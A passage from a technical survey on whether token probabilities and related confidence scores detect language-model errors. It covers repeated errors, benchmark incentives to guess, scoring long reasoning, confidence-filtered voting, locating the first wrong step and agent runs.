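| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.59 | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 0.69 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

No probability score reached an AUROC of 0.70, while the probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly. The probe also had an AUROC above 0.91 on each kind of error when the researchers left that kind out of training, so it had not merely memorised what particular errors look like.

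We should expect low scores if the model simply continues from the wrong value, because 162 is the clear next step once the context contains 112. All six scores cover only the text generated after the planted value. The model may well have given the planted value itself a low probability, which a developer with access to the input's token probabilities could check.

The probe detected errors almost perfectly, but this did not help predict which answers would be wrong. Among problems with a planted error, Goel and colleagues found that the probe did no better than chance at identifying those in which the error had spoiled an otherwise correct answer. In another experiment, the model redid the faulty step whenever the probe detected an error. The probe then gave far fewer warnings, but the final answers were no more accurate. Kumaran's probes of Gemma similarly predicted the model's commitment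 to an answer much better than the answer's correctness.

This part of the evidence is rough. Without reasoning, the models answered only 23 to 31% of the problems correctly even without a planted error, so there were few correct answers that an error could make wrong. In the two Llama models, the average margin predicted which answers would become wrong slightly better than the probe did, with an AUROC of about 0.6. One entropy score had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on both tasks in both models. This would be unusual unless the score was the same for every problem, so the score may not have worked as intended.

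### Errors the model repeats

A model that has learned a mistake from its training data may assign high probability to every token of its wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that large training sets contain many factual errors, which base models can reproduce. Later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but models still make many errors consistently.

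Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how hard such errors are to find. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all the samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several methods distinguished right answers from these errors and, separately, from the other errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, one of trivia and one of science questions.

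| Method | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Part of this drop follows from how the researchers selected the errors. An answer that appears in all 15 samples usually has a high probability, so the selected errors were the ones most likely to have probabilities similar to those of right answers. The results show that token probability does little to help detect mistakes a model repeats this consistently, but they don't show how well it detects errors in general.

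P(True) did better than token probability on self-consistent errors in six of the eight comparisons, but was still far from reliable. The largest gain came from combining the model's activations with those of a different model that had read the same answer. Different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 14B. But a second model can't help when both have learned the same misconception.

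Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size, while other errors became much less common. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training as possible causes, but they did not test either.

Reasoning before answering can also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models in which a setting turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. He sampled eight answers per problem and computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were identical:

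$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number of those that gave the answer $a$. If a model gives six wrong answers, four identical and two unique, $C$ is 12/30, or 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

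The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, so they did not necessarily make more repeated errors in total. But the remaining errors were harder to detect by comparing samples. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability of the answer indicated a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

### Strong associations that override the question

Some repeated errors come from an association that is usually right but doesn't fit the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, but many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking in the training data.

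Their theory compares how often the training data contain the misleading association and the relevant one. Under its assumptions,

$$\frac{P(\text{misleading answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(\text{misleading association})}{\pi(\text{relevant association})}$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency of each association in the training data. If the misleading one is 19 times as common and there are only two possible answers, the wrong answer gets a probability of at least about 0.95. This would produce a confident error even in a model that knows what happens at a car wash.

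The theory depends heavily on its assumptions, though. One is that the question doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations, but a good model should use the question to adjust that weight. Hu and colleagues accept that the result may not apply when the training data often contain both cues together, since the model can then learn which one matters. The theory shows how such an error could arise but can't be used to predict how often it will.

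Their tests show that recent commercial models still make mistakes of this kind. In one test, a short biography fits two similar scientists until a final fact rules one out. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate on 2,925 such questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models often made these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. A second test had 500 everyday choices, each with a tempting wrong option. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

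The researchers designed the questions to mislead, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers also counted wrong answers without measuring token probabilities, so some of the errors may have had a low top-1 probability that a threshold would have caught.

### Rewards for guessing

The way developers test models also affects how many errors the models make. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing instead of declining to answer raises its average score from 70 to 76 but adds an average of 24 errors.

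Taking off a point for each wrong answer would reverse the result, since guessing would then score 52 on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the instructions for each question, along with the confidence $t$ above which the model should answer. A wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, or nine points when $t$ is 0.9. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test of guessing would have little influence while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

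Guessing produces more errors, but not necessarily more high-probability errors. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would catch all 24 wrong guesses if each had a probability of 0.2, but none if training with rewards had raised that probability to 0.95.

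## Does the signal hold over long answers, reasoning and agent runs?

Most of the tests so far used short answers, whose content depends on a few tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent (a model that works in a loop and uses tools such as search engines or code) may write many more. Each token has a probability, and a developer who wants one score for the whole output has to combine these probabilities.

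### From many probabilities to one score

Suppose answer A has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.90 each. Answer B has 40 tokens, of which 39 have a probability of 0.99 and one, in the middle, has 0.40. The common ways of combining the probabilities disagree about which answer is surer:

| Score | A | B | Surer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all tokens | 0.35 | 0.27 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.97 | B |
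| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |
| Average of the lowest 10% of tokens | 0.90 | 0.84 | A |
| Lowest average over 5 tokens in a row | 0.90 | 0.87 | A |
| Lowest average over 10 tokens in a row | 0.90 | 0.93 | B |

The better ranking depends on which words the model was choosing between at the 0.40 token. If they were "increases" and "decreases", B should get the lower score, but if they were "Okay" and "Alright", B is probably the more certain answer.

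Multiplying token probabilities penalises length because each extra token multiplies the product by at most 1. If the average log-probability per token is −0.05, a text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.007, and one of 1,000 tokens about 2 × 10⁻²². These are correct probabilities for the exact text, since a longer text could have differed in more places. But a conclusion doesn't become less likely to be right just because its explanation is longer.

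Averaging removes this penalty, but predictable tokens can raise the average enough to obscure an uncertain one. If B had another 40 tokens at 0.99, its geometric mean would rise to 0.98 and the average of its lowest 10% would rise from 0.84 to 0.92, although the model would be no surer of the token at 0.40. The minimum would stay at 0.40, but it tends to fall as answers get longer, because a longer answer has more chances to include an unlikely token. If one token in 1,000 has a probability below 0.3, about 10% of 100-token answers will contain at least one, compared with more than 99% of 5,000-token answers.

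### Text becomes more predictable as it goes on

All of these scores treat a probability of 0.8 as the same evidence wherever it occurs. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, give a reason to doubt this. They measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right)$$

A branching factor of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the branching factor usually fell as the text went on, whether the model was answering exam questions or writing news and stories. It even fell when the prompt was a string of random characters.

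To find the cause of the decline, Yang and colleagues replaced the model's own earlier text with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more. This suggests that the decline comes mainly from the model's own output narrowing what is likely to follow. Instruction tuning lowered the branching factor throughout, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply, but it did not cause the decline.

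Suppose the typical top-1 probability is 0.6 near the start of a response and 0.95 near the end. A value of 0.8 then suggests confidence early on but doubt later. A fixed threshold would flag mostly tokens near the beginning, where low values are normal. A developer could correct for this by comparing each token with the usual value at the same position in similar responses. The correction would be rough, because uncertainty doesn't fall steadily and unexpected material can raise it again, as the random tokens did.

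The opening of a response may also be more informative because it varies more. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for the merits of a student essay, another argued against them, and a different model graded the arguments. In three of four comparisons, the spread of log-probabilities over the first three tokens best predicted the overall grade. In the fourth, the median over the whole response was the best predictor. The correlations were modest, at 0.32 to 0.38 for supportive arguments and about 0.20 for critical ones, and picking the best of many possible scores will have inflated them.

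### Choosing among several attempts

The strongest positive evidence comes from methods that generate many attempts at one problem and use token probabilities to choose among them. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, score each token by

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,1}$ to $p_{t,k}$ are the $k$ largest probabilities at that step. The score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With $k=3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1. But a near-tie can also score highly if the third candidate is unlikely enough. Probabilities of 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0001 give 3.5, although the model is torn between two tokens. The results below are therefore evidence for a related signal and not for the top-1 probability itself.

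Fu and colleagues average this score over windows of 2,048 tokens, so that a long run of easy text doesn't hide a low-confidence passage. They rate an attempt by its lowest-confidence window, by the lowest 10% of its windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. The window has to suit the length of the text, so *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reuses the method with windows of 64 tokens for problems that need shorter solutions.

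The tests used open-weight models on recent mathematics competitions, including the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT). In one version, the model completed 512 attempts, and a vote among only the 10% with the most confident endings decided the answer. Another version saved computation by stopping an attempt as soon as a window's confidence fell below a threshold. The table compares both with an ordinary majority vote among 512 attempts.

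| Model and test | One attempt | Majority vote | Most confident 10% vote | With early stopping | Tokens saved by early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 85% |
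| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 76% |

The 99.9% accuracy and 84.7% token saving in the paper's summary come from different versions of the method. The more accurate version had to complete all 512 attempts, while the version that saved the tokens reached 97.9%. Part of the saving came from a separate rule that stopped generation once one answer had 95% of the weighted vote. Each competition had only 30 problems, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

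When Fu and colleagues kept 10% of the attempts, accuracy rose a lot for DeepSeek-8B, hardly changed for Qwen3-32B and fell for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT. They attribute such losses to problems on which the model is confident in a wrong line of reasoning. Keeping 90% of the attempts gave results close to those of the majority vote, so most of the benefit and risk came from strict filtering.

Ranking attempts at the same problem is easier than judging a single attempt. Suppose a right attempt at one problem scores 0.80 and a wrong one 0.75, while on an easier problem a right attempt scores 0.95 and a wrong one 0.90. The right attempt scores higher on each problem, but no single threshold separates right from wrong across both, because the wrong attempt at 0.90 outscores the right one at 0.80. Comparing attempts at one problem cancels out the effects of its difficulty, subject and usual wording,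 so Fu and colleagues set a new stopping threshold for each problem, using 16 complete attempts. A user with only one answer can't make this comparison.

Voting can also produce the right answer when a filter keeps many wrong attempts, if those attempts give different answers. The right answer only needs more weight than any other single answer.

The most confident attempts aren't always the best reasoned. Pathak and colleagues scored attempts by the average probability of their least likely 10% of tokens and had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning out of 100. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average grade was 85.7 in the most confident half of attempts and 88.5 in the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7. In that model's most confident tenth, 79.3% of the answers were right, but the reasoning was often degenerate. Scoring attempts by the average log-probability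 of the whole text instead barely changed the ranking of the models.

### Spending more computation where the model is uncertain

Several 2026 methods use an uncertain token as a trigger for extra attempts. *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) starts with one attempt and splits it in two whenever the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens passes a threshold, up to a limit of 32 attempts. One copy continues with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely. Easy problems may never trigger a split, and the method can use the saved computation on problems that reached the limit.

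The baseline was 32 separate attempts at every problem. The table shows the share of HMMT problems that at least one attempt solved.

| Model | Fixed budget | Entropy trigger | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 50% | 57% | 28% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 57% | 47% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63% | 67% | 46% |

These gains help only if something, such as a test suite, can identify the right attempt. When a vote among the attempts decided the answer instead, a version that did not reallocate the saved computation matched the fixed budget for Qwen3 on AIME 2025 (70%) but did worse for DeepSeek (60% against 67%) and GPT-OSS (80% against 83%). The paper's largest improvements come from a fourth model, SmolLM 3B, whose ordinary attempts often got stuck repeating the same words. Another version scores higher by using the correct answers to decide which problems need more attempts, which a developer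 can't do in ordinary use.

Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, write up to 2,048 tokens of a single attempt, find the least confident position and generate 32 continuations from there. The formula they print lacks the minus sign in Fu and colleagues' definition and would select the most sharply peaked position instead, which is probably a misprint. They compared the method with a majority vote among 32 attempts that start from the beginning:

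| Model and test | Accuracy from the beginning | Accuracy from the uncertain token | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 80.1% | 81.8% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, graduate-level science | 62.1% | 63.2% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-8B, graduate-level science | 66.9% | 62.1% | 25% |
| Phi-4 14B, AIME 2024 | 77.8% | 77.0% | 8% |
| Phi-4 14B, graduate-level science | 67.3% | 70.1% | 3% |

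Sharing an opening can save at most 2,048 tokens per attempt, but Qwen3-8B's attempts at the AIME problems became about 6,000 tokens shorter on average. Most of that saving must have come from shorter continuations.

Neither baseline isolates the benefit of branching at uncertain tokens, because branching at random positions would also let attempts share their openings and might give similar accuracy. The earlier evidence that high-entropy tokens include most of the important choices makes an advantage plausible, but measuring it would require a comparison with random branching.

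Yang and colleagues advise branching early, because accuracy fell sharply when they regenerated a DeepSeek model's answers from the 25th or the 200th token. This result is hard to interpret, because resampling the end of a sampled text with the same model and settings gives texts from the same distribution, so average accuracy shouldn't change. The drop probably came from a difference in the settings or in how the researchers selected the original answers.

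### Finding the first wrong step

A developer might also want to know where a piece of reasoning went wrong. It helps to find the first wrong step, because later steps may inherit its error but follow correctly from it and have high probabilities.

*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that require combining several facts. The models wrote their reasoning as a list of structured steps, and GPT-4o marked each step right or wrong. The researchers dropped every wrong step after the first and measured how well several scores separated the remaining wrong steps from the right ones. The table gives the AUROCs.

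| Score for the step | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Phi-4-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Average token entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with correct solutions | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

P(True) was no better than guessing. The length-normalised probability was slightly worse than guessing for two models and much worse for DeepSeek, whose first errors tended to have higher probabilities than its correct steps. Entropy did better, and for Phi-4-Reasoning it matched the best method, which learns what correct solutions to a problem have in common. That method needs many sampled solutions and, in its main form, training problems with known answers.

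Text tends to become more predictable as a solution goes on, which could explain a below-chance result at detecting errors. Many correct steps come at the start, where top-1 probabilities are lower, whereas a first error can come at any point. If errors come later on average, they will tend to have higher probabilities even if the model is equally unsure early and late in the solution. Comparing steps at the same position would test this.

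The gap between 0.30 and 0.60 for DeepSeek is still surprising, because the two scores should rank long passages in much the same way. In a long sampled text, the average negative log-probability approaches the average entropy, which Yang and colleagues use to estimate the branching factor. Single steps are short enough for the scores to differ, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about both numbers. On grade-school mathematics, with all wrong steps included, entropy's score fell to between 0.41 and 0.52, so its advantage did not hold on every task.

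### Answers that the model settles before it reasons

The first wrong step matters most if the reasoning determines the answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how often it does in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They cut each piece of reasoning off at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, asked the model for an immediate answer at each cut, and recorded how often that answer matched its final one. Agreement should rise along the way if the reasoning determines the answer, whereas high agreement from the start means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began reasoning.

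They called a response prematurely confident if the rank correlation between agreement and position was below 0.4, and had another model, o3-mini, count the logical flaws. The responses came from two 32-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Flaws per response, premature | Flaws per response, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission test | 5.84 | 4.36 |
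| Multi-step stories | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large for common-sense questions but small for the science questions and stories. High agreement from the start can also be harmless, since a model that knows an easy answer doesn't need to work it out. But even among correct answers to common-sense questions, 12.5% of prematurely confident responses contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others (with a cut-off of 0.5).

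In one example, the model had to say which idea a man who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program might dislike. It wrote in its reasoning that he would probably favour "control model", but wrote nothing to support its final answer, "manual". At every point where the reasoning was cut off, including before it began, at least 92% of the model's immediate answers were "manual". The final answer would probably have had a high token probability, but nobody could have told from that probability that the written reasoning didn't support the answer.

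A similar problem arises when a service hides the reasoning and shows only the answer. The visible tokens depend on the hidden ones, so their probabilities show how sure the model is of the answer given the reasoning it happened to write. The model's overall probability for an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ it might have written:

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's lines of reasoning lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15, and each time the model gives the resulting answer a probability of 0.99. A user sees 0.99 whichever answer appears, although the overall probability of 12 is only about 0.60. If 12 is right, four in ten users will see a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99.

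Repeating the whole run several times would reveal this disagreement, but resampling only the visible answer would not. With an open-weight model, a developer can also read the probabilities within the reasoning, or stop the reasoning at several points and read the answer's probability at each. These checks can fail when every run reaches the same wrong conclusion. Reasoning also changes calibration in different directions on different problems, so a fixed discount on the visible probability would not correct for it.

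### Agent runs

An agent's output mixes reasoning with commands, file names and code, and some of these are much more predictable than others. The agent's context also includes tool results, which the model did not write.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight scientific fields. They recorded the log-probability of the top-1 token at every step for one of their three models, GPT-OSS-120B. The average was −0.20 (a typical probability of about 0.82) in fields where the agent follows a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. The average was −0.27 (about 0.76) in fields where the agent must form and test hypotheses or search for a strategy, such as identifying an unknown compound or planning a synthesis.

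Agents were also harder to help in the fields with lower probabilities. When agents were given the opening steps of an earlier successful run, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate in procedural work, such as training a model to predict material properties. In the fields with lower probabilities, only a nearly complete solution helped. Repeated success was also rare in those fields. When agents had to identify compounds or dissolved ions, the chance that all four to six attempts would succeed was below 5%.

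This comparison uses averages over whole fields, so it doesn't show that token probability can identify a failing run. Procedural work may have higher average probability because it contains more standard commands. Ríos-García and colleagues also found that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 82% of runs in the procedural fields, compared with 60% in the hypothesis-driven ones, so higher average probability did not come with more careful use of evidence.

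A drop in probability during a run can be a good sign. In a simulated agent task that Yang and colleagues ran, a model's next step was less predictable after feedback that contradicted part of its plan than after feedback that everything was going as expected. One would hope to see this if the model were taking the feedback into account. The effect was smaller in heavily tuned models. A developer who treated every drop as a fault would interrupt agents that were reconsidering their plans, and might miss agents that ignored the feedback.

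### When to look something up or ask a person

Token probability has a clearer record as a trigger for retrieving documents, at least for short answers. In Xie and colleagues' trivia experiment, looking up the lowest-scoring quarter of the questions gave about half the possible accuracy gain, roughly twice what a random quarter would give on average. The model had to write a short answer and judge it before the score could be used to decide whether to retrieve documents.

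The case for using top-1 probability to decide when to ask a person is weaker. When Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted low-probability tokens in code, programmers did not repair the code measurably faster or better. False alarms are a bigger problem in agent runs because the system checks so many tokens. Even if only one harmless token in 10,000 triggered a question, an agent would needlessly interrupt the user five times on average in a run of 50,000 tokens.

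A developer could reduce false alarms by checking only the tokens that determine an action, such as the name of the file to delete or the recipient of a payment. If the model gives one file name a probability of 0.55 and another 0.40, the agent can show the user both names and ask which one to delete.
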